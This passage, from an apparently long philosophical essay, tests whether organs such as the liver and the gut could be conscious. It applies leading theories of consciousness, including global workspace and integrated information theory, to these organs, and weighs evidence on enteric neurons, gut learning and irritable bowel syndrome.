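Levin could reply that we learn about pain in animals in much the same way. A vet gives a limping dog a painkiller, and if the dog then walks normally, that is evidence that it was in pain. This is a fair point, but the treatment is informative because we have reason to think such drugs relieve felt pain in humans, and because dogs resemble humans in the relevant parts of their nervous systems. The success of a voltage change in a flatworm or a tadpole has no such connection with anything a person feels.

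If rewards could train a tissue to take a costly detour, and the tissue gave up the detour once the rewards stopped, that would at least resemble behaviour that researchers treat as a marker of valence in animals. The extra eyes, two-headed flatworms and regrown frog legs came from voltage changes or brief drug treatments. On the axis of persuadability, these interventions are closer to adjusting a thermostat than to training a dog, because none of them rewarded the tissue for anything it did.

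## Theories of consciousness applied to cells and organs

The tissue experiments don't give a reason to connect something an organ does with something it feels, but a theory of consciousness could. In *Brains and Where Else?*, Rouleau and Levin found very little in the leading theories that ties consciousness to brains. They are largely right, but theories that don't require neurons still have other requirements, and there is little evidence that a liver meets them.

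### Taking the neurons out of a theory

For each theory, Rouleau and Levin asked which features single out brains and whether those features also occur elsewhere. According to a reader's comment under the SelfAwarePatterns post, they took twenty-odd theories from a review by Seth and Tim Bayne, replaced the words for neurons and brain regions with more general ones, and considered which theories survived. Levin's laboratory has a tool that makes similar substitutions in the abstracts of neuroscience papers, changing "neuron" to "cell" and "millisecond" to "minutes" or "hours". Levin says that after a few such changes, the abstract could belong to a developmental biology paper.

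Rouleau and Levin conclude that most theories of consciousness describe very similar operations, and that theorists focus on brains because of "convention and limitations of imagination". Convention has certainly played a part. *Gut consciousness* points out that researchers have mostly studied the brain and treated the rest of the body as something the brain represents.

Replacing "neurons" with "cells" and "cortex" with "tissue" in a theory of consciousness doesn't show that the theory applies to an organ. For example, "neurons with long fibres send a signal to the whole cortex" becomes "cells with long fibres send a signal to the whole tissue". The new sentence makes sense, so the idea of sending a signal everywhere doesn't depend on neurons. But the sentence is false of the liver, whose cells have no long fibres. Anyone who wants to apply a theory to an organ has to check whether the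 rewritten theory is true of that organ, as well as whether it makes sense.

The claim that the theories are similar is also doubtful. In 2022, supporters of four theories debated one another in Amsterdam, and Seth later added a fifth. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, report that the theorists disagreed about far more than they agreed on, including which states are conscious. For example, they disagreed about inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. Victor Lamme thinks people consciously see the unnoticed object but cannot report it. Stanislas Dehaene and Stephen Fleming think they don't consciously see it. Melanie Boly thinks they might experience some of its simple features without experiencing what kind of object it is. Given this much disagreement about human vision, the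 theorists are unlikely to agree about whether an organ such as the liver is conscious.

### Global workspace theory

The brain does a great deal unconsciously, in specialised systems that work side by side. In Dehaene's theory, information becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons selects it, amplifies it and makes it available to all these systems at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. Dehaene calls this sudden process ignition. In an experiment from Pieter Roelfsema's laboratory, monkeys reported whether they had seen a very faint dot. Their visual areas responded strongly to the dot whether or not they reported it. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex ignited only when the monkeys reported a dot, including when they reported one that had not been there.

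Dehaene does not think a workspace has to be made of neurons. He says that a phone would be conscious if its apps could exchange information flexibly to reach a goal, instead of working independently as they do now. So Rouleau and Levin are right about this theory.

A global workspace has to select one content from several, hold it after the stimulus has gone, and keep the others out in the meantime. A liver has something like specialised systems, because the cells near its incoming blood vessels do different work from those near the outgoing ones. It also receives signals that reach every cell, such as insulin. But insulin arrives from outside regardless of what the liver's cells are doing, so the cells don't select it.

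Researchers could look for something like ignition in liver tissue by giving it two weak chemical signals at once. The result would resemble ignition if the response to one signal suddenly spread through the tissue, continued after the chemical had gone, and delayed the response to the other. The tissue would also have to use the information flexibly, for tasks that the signal doesn't normally affect. Nobody appears to have found anything like this in a liver.

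Even a positive result might not satisfy Dehaene's supporters. SelfAwarePatterns notes that an office computer network could count as a simple workspace under the theory alone, but that the theory's supporters assume much more, such as a body with senses, the ability to act, memories of particular events and imagination. The more of these conditions a theorist requires, the fewer animals qualify, but a theorist who wants to include all animals will probably have to include many other things as well.

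### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme's theory makes it more plausible that organs could be conscious. He thinks a workspace explains only how people can report what they already experience. When a person looks at something, signals first travel forward through the visual areas, which detect colours, movement and even faces without the person experiencing them. Experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones, combining the separate features into one scene.

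Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017) tested this with Kanizsa figures, arrangements of notched discs that make people see a shape that isn't there. They sometimes hid the figure by quickly showing another image after it, which disrupts feedback in the visual cortex. Activity there still reflected how strongly the discs contrasted with the background, but the second image disrupted the signs of the illusory shape. Overloading people's attention did not disrupt these signs. Lamme concludes that combining features depends on feedback and not on attention.

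On this view, an organ needs feedback to have experiences, but it doesn't need attention, thought or any way of reporting them. A liver has plenty of feedback, since its cells exchange signals in both directions and the products of many chemical reactions slow down the reactions that make them. But feedback is very common, even where consciousness seems to be absent. Lamme mentions the spinal cord, which most researchers don't consider part of the basis of conscious experience, and says that some feedback must continue even in a deeply unconscious brain. He accepts that the theory has a "missing ingredient" and needs to specify what kind of feedback, and how much, produces experience.

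No one has identified what consciousness requires besides feedback, so for now the best available test is whether feedback does in the liver what it does in vision. Liver cells would have to respond differently to the same local chemical depending on the pattern across the whole tissue. Blocking the signals coming back from the rest of the tissue would have to remove this difference while leaving the cells' normal response to the chemical intact. A positive result would make the liver a better candidate for consciousness than the spinal cord's simpler reflexes, but it would not show that the liver met the unidentified requirement.

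### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a person consciously sees an apple only if their visual system represents the apple and they are also in some way aware of being in that state. This awareness requires a second representation, directed at the first. In Fleming's version, the second representation can be fairly simple. It tracks how reliable the first one is, without conscious reflection, so that the brain can distinguish a real apple from noise in its own visual system.

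Higher-order theorists disagree about how detailed the second representation must be. Fleming thinks its computational role matters more than its location in the brain, so neurons are not essential here either. But sensitivity to the surroundings is not enough for consciousness; Fleming mentions that plants, cameras and thermometers have it, though most people don't think they are conscious. The same is true of the liver's ability to detect sugar, unless something in the liver also monitors how good the detection is.

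To find such a monitor, an experimenter could make the sugar supply to a piece of liver fluctuate at random around a constant average. The monitor would have to be a separate state that tracked how reliable the signal was, at both high and low sugar levels, and that affected how the liver used the signal. Cells that only reacted less to a noisy supply would not qualify. It should also be possible to change this state alone, just as magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex can change how confident people are about what they saw without changing how accurate they are.

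### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and reduces its errors, either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Seth describes this as a theory *for* consciousness science rather than a theory *of* consciousness, because it doesn't yet distinguish conscious predictions from unconscious ones. But it explains some features of experience quite well. For instance, when each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture and then the other. On one model, the brain's best guess is one picture until unexplained signals from the other eye build up and make it switch.

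The theory applies easily to a liver, because a set point for blood sugar can count as a prediction and any correction as reducing a prediction error. In its most general form, known as the free energy principle, the theory covers every physical system that maintains its organisation against disturbance. That includes livers, bacteria and everything else alive, so this form of the theory can't be used to determine which living things have experiences. Mudrik and colleagues raise a similar worry about brains, since if almost any circuit can count as reducing prediction errors, it is unclear what finding would refute the theory.

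A more demanding version might require the liver to have a model of what causes its signals. A liver would show evidence of such a model if it learned to expect a meal and reacted when the meal didn't arrive, but nobody has shown a liver doing this without the nervous system. Even that result would show only that the liver makes predictions, which doesn't establish that it has experiences.

Seth suggests that emotional experience comes from the brain's predictions about the condition of the body. If so, signals from the liver help determine how a person feels, as the contributory thesis claims, but the liver need not feel anything itself.

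### Integrated information theory

In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch ask why the brain generates consciousness and the liver and heart don't. Their answer comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed. The theory bases its requirements for a conscious physical system on properties that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified and definite. A unified experience requires a system whose parts affect one another so strongly that the whole has causal powers its separate parts lack. Φ measures the degree of this integration.

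Two switches are enough to show the idea. Each is either 0 or 1, and a rule sets the next position of both. To find out how far they form a whole, cut the influence of one on the other, replace it with a coin toss, and calculate the loss:

loss = log₂(p_intact / p_cut).

Here p_intact is the probability of the next state in the intact system, and p_cut is the probability of the same state after the cut. In this simplified version, Φ is the smallest loss from any cut. Switch A starts at 1 and switch B starts at 0.

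| Rule | Next state (A, B) | Loss from cutting A's influence on B | Loss from cutting B's influence on A | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies itself | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copies itself and B copies A | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Each copies the other | 0, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If A affects B but B doesn't affect A, removing any influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is positive only if a system's parts affect one another. The calculation in the full theory also includes the possible causes of the present state and uses a more elaborate measure.

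In any large system, many overlapping groups of parts will have some Φ, but the exclusion postulate allows only the group with the highest value to be conscious. Suppose a third switch, C, copies A. Switch A still copies B, except that one time in a hundred it copies C instead. If A is at 1 and the others are at 0, the pair A and B has a Φ of about 0.99 bits. All three together have only about 0.007 bits, because cutting C's influence on A makes almost no difference. According to the theory, the pair has a minimal experience, the group of three has none, and C plays no direct part in the pair's experience.

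The brain and liver affect each other mainly through the blood and fairly few nerves, so the brain alone probably has a higher Φ than the brain and liver together. That would exclude the liver from the person's experience, but the liver could still have an experience of its own, because the exclusion postulate applies only to overlapping systems. Integrated information theory is therefore the most compatible of the five theories with the partial-subject thesis.

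However, the liver would also need to have more Φ than any of its parts. It consists of roughly a million small units called lobules, which do much the same work side by side. Boly says that the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain, contributes nothing directly to experience because its modules break up into many small systems with very little Φ each. A liver might break up in the same way, in which case its million lobules, or its billions of cells, would each be faintly conscious, but the liver as a whole would not be conscious.

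But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that the theory would make a large grid of simple connected elements highly conscious. Liver cells form at least a rough grid, in sheets one cell thick where each cell connects to its neighbours. Whether this produces a high Φ depends on how precisely each cell's state affects the next cell's, which nobody knows.

Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain or a liver. As a rough substitute in people, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex when people are awake or dreaming, and short and simple in deep, dreamless sleep. One could similarly disturb a few liver cells and record how calcium signals spread. But Mudrik and colleagues point out that the results in people are compatible with other theories, so a complex response in a liver would not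 show that the liver had a high Φ, let alone an experience.

Integrated information theory also fits badly with Rouleau and Levin's focus on shared operations. Boly regards experience as a structure of causes and effects rather than a computation or a function. On her view, a self-driving car could recognise everything on the road without having any visual experience. Similarly, however well a liver regulated blood sugar, this would not be evidence that it had experiences.

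### Correlates and explanations

A more basic objection to the method is that the theories may not apply to something like a liver at all. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Adam Shriver and the researcher Michael St. Jules raised it in a 2022 report on whether brains contain many conscious subsystems. Scientists develop these theories by comparing brain activity when people report an experience with brain activity when they don't. At most, this identifies the processes that accompany reported experience in humans. It doesn't establish what experience is, so it can't show whether something that makes no reports is conscious.

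Ignition, feedback and complex electrical responses might be reliable signs of consciousness in brains without being what makes something conscious, in which case they could mislead us about cells and other organs. Body temperature is a similar kind of sign. A temperature of 41°C usually indicates illness in a person but is normal in a chicken, so a doctor who had studied only people could mistake a healthy chicken for a sick one.

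Most of the experimental evidence doesn't bear on whether a liver is ever conscious of anything, which makes the objection stronger. Mudrik and colleagues cite a database of 503 experiments on the theories other than predictive processing. Of those on Lamme's theory, 97% concern what a person is conscious of at a given moment, not what makes a person conscious at all. The figures for the workspace theory and higher-order theories are 72% and 71%. Only for integrated information theory do most experiments, 81%, concern the second question, and even these typically compare the same brain in different states, such as waking and sleep. Browning and Veit identified the same gap between two tasks in the use of human indicators for other organisms.

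Someone who reads the theories as explanations can reasonably reply that a system could be conscious without being able to report it. According to Cleeremans et al. (2025), the field is gradually moving from finding correlates to testing theories. In the Amsterdam debate, Dehaene and Fleming both said that reports are only a way of studying experience, not what they want to explain. Dehaene also holds that consciousness *is* a computational property. If he is right, anything with that property is conscious, just as anything made of H₂O is water, whatever it looks like.

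Levin makes a similar comparison with electromagnetism. People once thought that lightning, magnets and light were quite different things, until a theory showed that they were aspects of one phenomenon, which extended beyond what anyone could see. The comparison supports Levin's hope that a good theory of mind would reach beyond familiar cases. But Heinrich Hertz confirmed that invisible radio waves exist by building a device that detected them. There is no such detector for experience in a liver, so a theory's prediction that the liver is conscious would remain unconfirmed, however well the theory worked for people.

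This reply also helps defenders of organ consciousness less than one might expect. If global workspace theory explains consciousness, a liver without a workspace isn't conscious. Likewise, if Fleming's theory explains it, a liver without the monitoring he describes isn't conscious. If the theories only identify correlates of consciousness, they leave open whether organs are conscious. Rouleau and Levin need a theory that correctly explains consciousness and whose criteria organs meet. Integrated information theory might be one, and perhaps Lamme's theory once its missing ingredient is added. The enteric nervous system would probably come closer than the liver to meeting the criteria of several theories.

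Dehaene thinks none of these theories of consciousness, including his own, is yet precise enough to be called a "theory". That is a good reason not to use their current wording to test whether an organ is conscious.

### The theory that every cell is conscious

The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their colleagues argue that experience began with the first cells about 3.8 billion years ago and that every living cell has it. They call this theory the cellular basis of consciousness. Bacteria sense their surroundings, remember recent conditions and move accordingly. Reber and colleagues regard this as cognition and treat "cognition", "sentience" and "consciousness" as near-synonyms.

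Robinson and colleagues object that something can process information without feeling anything, so merging the words assumes what the theory is supposed to prove. This defeats that argument, though it doesn't show that cells feel nothing. They also complain that the theory has become more extravagant. Originally, it attributed to cells only the simplest kind of experience. In the later version, cells that cooperate in a body must each know what other cells know. There is experimental evidence of this ability only in a few animals, such as apes, dolphins and crows.

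Robinson and colleagues also raise a weaker objection. The nervous system unconsciously carries out reflexes, plans movements and responds to images too brief to notice, and they cite the argument that this would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. But these processes are unconscious for the *person*. A neuron could have a tiny experience of its own that the person doesn't share, much as an audience can be unaware of what one of its members is thinking.

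They also overstate the agreement against Reber when they write that all the standard theories limit consciousness to many-celled organisms with neurons and a fairly complex brain. This doesn't fit Dehaene's remark about phones, and their own summary of integrated information theory allows some consciousness in simple, nonliving things. That summary counts every system whose parts interact as conscious, which leaves out the theory's exclusion postulate. Rouleau and Levin read the theories better here. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of reviving brains after death, treats cellular consciousness as the most speculative possibility under discussion, but also calls the reply that a cell isn't a neuron "not entirely convincing".

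The better reason to doubt that cells are conscious is that Reber and colleagues offer no plausible mechanism for experience in a cell, and no observation that would be surprising if cells had no experience. They argue that their theory avoids a bias towards humans and settles when consciousness first evolved. Robinson and colleagues concede that the usual theories might be biased, but reply that being convenient doesn't make a theory true. They suggest identifying signs of the most basic human experience, rather than of self-awareness or abstract thought, and looking for those signs in other organisms.

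Even if Reber's theory that individual cells are conscious were true, it wouldn't follow that livers are conscious. A liver could consist of billions of conscious cells without having any experience of its own, just as a crowd of conscious people need not itself be conscious. To show that the liver is conscious too, the theory would need an account of how small experiences combine. Under the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, a conscious cell could not even be part of a conscious liver.

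### Anaesthetics and neurotransmitters in plants

Plants are a useful test case because they have no neurons but share some of the chemistry of animal brains. In 2018, Ken Yokawa, Baluška and colleagues exposed Venus flytraps to ether. The plants stopped producing the electrical signals that normally close their traps, then recovered when the ether was gone. Reber and colleagues ask why a species that feels no pain should be sensitive to compounds that block pain.

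Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on components that many cells have. In humans, these include potassium channels, microtubules, and receptors for the signalling molecules glutamate, GABA and acetylcholine. Plant cells also have ion channels and microtubules, so ether can interfere with those cells whether or not plants feel anything. Anaesthetics block pain in people because of what these channels and receptors do in a nervous system.

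Reber and colleagues also suggest that wounded plants relieve their own stress with the anaesthetic compounds they make. Robinson and colleagues reply that plants store compounds such as cocaine and morphine in sealed compartments or special cells. When an animal chews through these stores, the compounds escape, but the broken cells are already dead. Cell walls and plugs in the channels between cells protect the living cells nearby. The compounds therefore reach the animal rather than the tissue that supposedly needs relief, as expected of a defence against being eaten.

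The argument from neurotransmitters fails for much the same reason. A molecule can have one role in a brain and another elsewhere, as the protein CREB does in neurons and in a fasting person's liver. Glutamate and GABA are older than nervous systems, and in plants they seem to help with hormone signalling. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* moves towards GABA because it infects plant roots, which release GABA.

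These points apply to Levin's longer lists of shared mechanisms, which include neurotransmitters and microtubules. If an anaesthetic changed how a liver worked, the result would mainly confirm that liver cells have some of the same molecular parts as neurons. A more informative experiment would use the concentration at which people lose consciousness. In an anaesthetised animal, signals still travel forward through the visual areas, but the feedback that Lamme considers essential to consciousness disappears. If the same dose abolished coordination across the liver but left each cell's own responses intact, the liver would at least resemble the brain in a respect that matters to Lamme's theory.

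### The argument from gradual development

Levin's appeal to the gradual development of an egg into an adult doesn't depend on any particular theory of consciousness. In a passage quoted under the SelfAwarePatterns post, Rouleau and Levin draw from it the stronger conclusion that "a kind of panpsychism" should be the baseline assumption unless someone gives a principled reason for a discontinuity. *Taming of the abrupt emergence* reconstructs a related argument from Levin's work and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how understanding develops out of mere competence, and defends a modest version of the conclusion.

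The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An adult human is conscious.
2. The adult developed from an egg through a series of very small changes.
3. No very small change can turn something wholly without consciousness into something conscious.
4. So the egg already had some consciousness.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Imagine a large number of cells with no connections between them, and add connections at random, one at a time. Let c be the average number of connections per cell, and S the share of all the cells that belong to the largest connected group. For a very large number of cells, S is the largest solution of

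S = 1 − e^(−cS).

As long as c is 1 or less, S is zero, so even the largest group is a negligible part of the whole. That group contains roughly 18% of the cells at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5, and 80% at 2. Each step adds a single connection, and someone watching only the two cells involved would see nothing special about any step. Yet a tissue-wide network that did not exist during the first half of this process is clearly present by the end.

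Consciousness might have a real beginning even though development is gradual. Dehaene compares ignition to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, and a system with too few connections would never ignite. In human development, the fibres that carry signals from the senses to the cortex connect with it only at around 24 weeks of pregnancy. A workspace theorist could therefore give a principled reason why an egg has no experience, which is what Rouleau and Levin ask for. The reason is only as good as the theory, but it shows that gradual development and a real beginning are compatible.

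Defenders of continuity could reply that a group of cells can be more or less connected, but it is hard to imagine a state in which there is only *sort of* something it is like to be an embryo. If there are no borderline cases, experience must begin at an exact moment, and any exact moment seems arbitrary. This reply has some force against a theorist who can't say where the threshold lies. But if a theory identified a threshold, the moment when an embryo crossed it wouldn't be arbitrary. SelfAwarePatterns instead treats "conscious" as a word with no precise boundary, in which case nobody has to find the exact moment.

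The argument also proves too much, because the egg itself came from simpler materials by small steps. The same reasoning would trace consciousness back to the food the mother ate and finally to atoms. SelfAwarePatterns doubts that Rouleau and Levin would call electrons conscious, and notes that if they wouldn't, they too have to explain how consciousness emerges, but at a lower level than most people do. If they would, the argument gives no more reason to think a liver is conscious than to think a stone is.

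Even if an egg has some experience, it doesn't follow that a liver does, because cells can lose abilities and structures as they specialise. For example, a mature red blood cell descends from the egg through an unbroken series of small changes, but has no nucleus, although the egg had one. Levin recommends asking "what kind and how much" consciousness something has instead of whether it has any. That may well be a better question, provided it allows for the answer that something has no consciousness.

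## The gut as a candidate with its own nervous system

The gut is a much stronger candidate for a mind than the liver, because its wall contains a large network of neurons that can control movement without the brain. Gregor Hasler, a psychiatrist at the University of Fribourg, set out the case in *Gut consciousness* (October 2026). Hasler thinks the gut contributes a great deal to what a person experiences, but leaves open whether it has experiences of its own. That seems right, although some of his evidence supports less than he suggests.

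### Neurons in the gut and the heart

The enteric nervous system consists of small clusters of neurons joined by nerve fibres. One layer lies between the gut's two sheets of muscle and mainly controls movement. Another lies nearer the inner lining and mainly controls the passage of water, salts and nutrients. Hasler counts at least 17 classes of enteric neuron. *The enteric nervous system* (Annahazi and Schemann, 2020) describes sensory neurons that respond to stretch, acidity and nutrients, interneurons that pass signals on, and motor neurons that act on muscle and lining. The gut therefore has complete reflex circuits, while most other internal organs relay what they sense to the brain and spinal cord, as *Minding the gut* points out.

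Estimates of the number of neurons in the gut differ widely. Furness (2012), in *The enteric nervous system and neurogastroenterology*, gives 400 to 600 million for humans, and Hasler uses this figure. Annahazi and Schemann give 200 to 600 million for mammals. *How big is the little brain in the gut*, the first comprehensive count, gives lower totals of 168 million for humans, 14.6 million for guinea pigs and 2.6 million for mice. The researchers stained samples from the whole digestive tract and found an average of about 38,000 neurons per square centimetre of human gut. They took the size of the human gut from earlier publications, so the total could be wrong, but a gut 20% longer and 20% wider than they assumed would still have only about 240 million neurons.

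The lower figure still makes the gut's network about as large as the spinal cord's, but a large number of neurons isn't enough for consciousness. The human cerebellum has roughly 69 billion, about 400 times as many as the gut by this count, yet people born without one are conscious.

The heart is the next strongest candidate after the gut. Hasler estimates that the heart's own network has tens of thousands of neurons, thousands of times fewer than the gut's. These neurons can manage some reflexes locally, and their properties can change. *Long‐term spinal cord stimulation modifies canine intrinsic cardiac neuronal properties* reports that long-term electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in dogs made signalling between the heart's neurons more reliable at high frequencies, while an hour of stimulation had little effect. So neurons in both organs are plastic, but the gut has far more of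 them, and they control a wider range of behaviour, including mixing, pushing and expelling food, secreting fluid and adjusting blood flow.

### What the gut does without the brain

When food stretches the intestine, the muscle behind the food contracts and the muscle ahead of it relaxes, which pushes the food along. William Bayliss and Ernest Starling observed this peristaltic reflex in 1899 after cutting all the intestine's connections with the brain and spinal cord. Pieces of human or animal intestine can keep moving in a dish for at least a week, according to *The intestines have their own "brain"* (2020), Faszination Forschung's profile of the physiologist Michael Schemann.

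The profile also wrongly says that a heart would stop if someone cut its nerves. A transplanted heart beats without them because its own pacemaker cells set the rhythm. So movement that continues after the nerves are cut doesn't have to come from neurons, and the stomach's waves don't come from them either. The intestine, however, needs its neurons to push its contents along. Babies with Hirschsprung disease lack enteric neurons in the last part of the bowel, and that part doesn't push anything along, although its muscle is intact and nerves from outside still reach it.

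Furness warns that the enteric nervous system as a whole "is not autonomous". It dominates in the small and large intestines, but circuits in the brainstem control swallowing, the brain strongly influences the stomach, and the spinal cord controls defecation. Cutting the vagus nerves, which run from the brainstem to the chest and abdomen, paralyses the upper oesophagus. Hasler's description of the gut as an organ that makes most of its own decisions fits the intestines much better than the rest of the digestive tract.

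Hasler also treats contractions that travel for metres as a sign of "genuinely global computation", arguing that the gut must combine information from its entire length at once. Annahazi and Schemann describe a simpler arrangement, in which motor neurons reach only about a centimetre and interneurons either trigger the same reflex in the next stretch or fail to, leaving the contraction where it is. A stadium crowd can produce a wave in the same way, with each person watching only their neighbours. The speeds fit this account. *Computational simulations and Ca2+ imaging reveal that slow synaptic depolarizations* reports that enteric fibres carry signals at 20 to 50 centimetres per second, but contractions move along a mouse's colon at about 0.3 centimetres per second.

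The gut has far more neurons than nerve fibres connecting it to the brain. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* estimates that a human vagus nerve has about 112,000 fibres in the neck and 83,000 in the abdomen, though samples varied widely. *Without getting under your skin* gives up to 200,000 for the right vagus and about 100,000 for the left. Roughly 80% of the fibres carry signals towards the brain, though *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* puts the share below the diaphragm nearer 70%. If each of the two nerves has 83,000 fibres, there is about one vagal fibre for every thousand enteric neurons. Hasler adds that the spinal connections are comparably sparse.

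This bottleneck might mean that the gut is a separate system, but sense organs can have similar bottlenecks. A human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and only about a million fibres to the brain, and hardly anyone thinks that the retina sees anything by itself. Unlike the retina, the gut controls its own movements, which is a better reason to take it seriously as a candidate for having a mind.

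### Evidence that enteric neurons learn

*To learn, to remember, to forget* (Schemann, Frieling and Enck, 2020) reviews the evidence that the gut learns and gives examples of habituation, sensitization and conditioning. Schemann and Annahazi write in their overview that the gut seems able to learn, but that this has not yet been rigorously proved or disproved. Enck's summary of the review for Gut Microbiota for Health, *Is there evidence that supports learning and memory in the gut*, adds that there is no evidence of explicit learning, the kind that people can consciously recall.

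Sensitization has the best support. Furness, Clerc and Kunze's *Memory in the enteric nervous system* describes experiments on sensory neurons in the last part of the guinea pig's small intestine. The researchers stimulated the fibres leading to these neurons once a second for one to thirty minutes, and the neurons stayed more excitable for up to three and a half hours. A half-second test current, which had produced at most three impulses before the stimulation, produced more afterwards. Repeated rounds of stimulation increased the effect. The likely cause is a chemical change in potassium channels, similar to one in a sea slug's sensory neurons.

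Whole reflexes can change too. In an experiment by Holzer that Furness and colleagues discuss, drugs weakened the reflexes of isolated intestine. Stretching the tissue for five seconds every two minutes, over 10 to 20 minutes, then strengthened the reflexes. The brain can't have caused this, because it wasn't connected to the intestine.

Illness and poisons produce similar changes, which are harder to interpret as memory. *Neuroinflammation in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that a brief stimulus can leave sensory neurons in an inflamed gut over-excitable for up to three hours. In isolated guinea-pig intestine, cholera toxin made the sensory neurons between the muscle layers respond to smaller currents and for longer, but didn't affect similar neurons nearer the lining (*Cholera Toxin Induces Sustained Hyperexcitability in Myenteric, but Not Submucosal, AH Neurons*). The toxin locks a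 signalling protein in its active state, so the neurons may still have been poisoned. Enck also mentions that gut movement can stay disturbed long after inflammation, even in isolated segments, but tissue damage could explain some of that without any learning.

*Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a net of neurons but no brain. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* describes how researchers ruled out fatigue as the explanation for one case of habituation in the animal. In 1905, Wagner found that *Hydra* stopped contracting after repeated touches, but this could have been due to fatigue. About fifty years later, Rushforth and colleagues showed that animals that had stopped responding to touch still contracted in response to light. Annahazi and Schemann regard *Hydra*'s nerve net as equivalent to an enteric nervous system. Enck reports that the gut also habituates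 and recovers, which is easy to believe if *Hydra* can do the same.

The evidence for conditioning is much weaker. Enck argues that the gut's reflexes "may be conditioned at least in the short term" because they grow when a stimulus is repeated, but acknowledges that more sensitive sensors could also explain this. A response that grows when a single stimulus is repeated is sensitization, not conditioning. To test for conditioning, a researcher could repeatedly brush the lining of an isolated piece of colon lightly just before stretching it somewhere else, then brush it without stretching it. If the piece came to react to the brush as it did to the stretch, and unpaired controls did not, the gut would have learned an association without a brain.

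It is also unclear how long the gut could keep what it learned. Hasler describes every gut as a historical record of what a person has eaten and survived, because most enteric neurons don't divide and so can accumulate changes over a lifetime. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Discover Death and Rebirth of the Gut Brain* reports that in healthy adult mice, many neurons in the small intestine died and new ones replaced them. Hasler acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether adults make new enteric neurons. If human enteric neurons are replaced at a similar rate, a memory could last a lifetime only if it survived the death of the cells that first stored it.

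### Hasler's two theses

Hasler separates two claims that discussions of the "second brain" often combine. According to the contributory thesis, states that begin in the gut and are partly processed there, such as nausea, fullness and urgency, make up a large share of what it is like to be a person. The person is still the only subject. According to the partial-subject thesis, the same body also contains a second, much simpler subject, whose experiences are not the person's. Either thesis could be true without the other, though Hasler finds it less plausible that the gut has experiences of its own but contributes little to the person's.

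The second thesis is demanding because Hasler holds that an experience must be about something, such as a stretched wall, and must be present to a subject, even one with no concept of itself. The gut's experiences would be states such as comfort, discomfort, urgency or calm, without thoughts, language or any awareness of distant objects. An organ that regulated itself in complicated ways would not qualify if its states were not present to a subject. Hasler admits the evidence doesn't rule out that the gut is such an organ. Introspection doesn't help, because a person would have no access to the gut's separate experiences even if they existed.

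Most of the evidence supports only the contributory thesis, as Hasler says. For instance, some cells in the gut's lining form synapses with the vagus nerve and send signals towards the brain within milliseconds. This helps explain how the gut's contents can affect what a person feels, but it gives no reason to think that the gut has feelings of its own.

### How the gut fares under different theories

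The gut fits global workspace theory least well. Nobody has shown that it has the competition and ignition that a workspace requires, although it combines information about nutrients, acidity, tension and microbes over several hours, and Hasler compares it to a clearing house. Hasler suggests looking at the giant backward contraction that comes before vomiting, which within seconds stops other activity along much of the small intestine. This is a sensible place to look, but the brainstem coordinates vomiting and acts on the gut through the vagus. The contraction may therefore be a response to signals from the brainstem, so researchers would have to find the same pattern in a gut disconnected from the brain.

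Under integrated information theory, whether the gut has its own mind depends on whether it is more integrated by itself than together with the brain. Hasler thinks it could be, because the link between them is narrow, but nobody has measured whether it is. Hasler doesn't discuss whether the gut, like the liver, might break up into many small systems. If the gut works largely as a chain of short, similar circuits, the theory could imply a long row of tiny subjects instead of a single mind.

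Predictive processing can easily describe the gut, but Hasler recognises that it can also describe thermostats. Better evidence would be that the gut gives less weight to unreliable signals, responds in advance, and revises its predictions when they fail. Hasler's example of an advance response is the secretion of digestive juices at the sight or smell of food, but the brain triggers this, as it does the early release of insulin.

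Enactive theories, which treat thinking as an activity of the whole body in its surroundings, fit the gut very well because it constantly senses the results of its own movements. But they imply only that the gut contributes to a person's thinking, so they support the contributory thesis and not the claim that the gut itself thinks.

Hasler also uses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's approach, which looks for a cluster of markers without choosing a theory. The gut's markers supposedly include sensitization to harmful stimuli, conditioning, effects of opioids, and responses that combine chemical and mechanical information. Conditioning is doubtful for the reasons above. Opioids do affect the gut directly. They reduce the release of a transmitter that makes its muscles contract, which is partly why they cause constipation. But this shows only that the cells have parts the drug can act on, as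 with ether in plants.

### Irritable bowel syndrome and drugs that act on the gut

People with irritable bowel syndrome have pain and disturbed bowel movements without visible damage that explains them. Their guts are often unusually sensitive, so it takes less stretching to cause pain. In 2009, Schemann's group found that substances released by the gut lining of patients made enteric neurons fire intensely, whereas substances from healthy people did not. So in at least some patients, the illness seems to involve the gut's own neurons and not just worry about the gut.

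Hasler sees such illnesses as errors in the gut's model of its own condition, and notes that they respond to cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnotherapy and drugs that act on the brain. That response is better evidence of the brain's role than of the gut's. The pain is also the patient's. Faszination Forschung explains that people feel pain in the gut only when certain brain centres receive enough signals from it. This doesn't rule out a second subject that feels its own pain, but nothing about the illness requires one.

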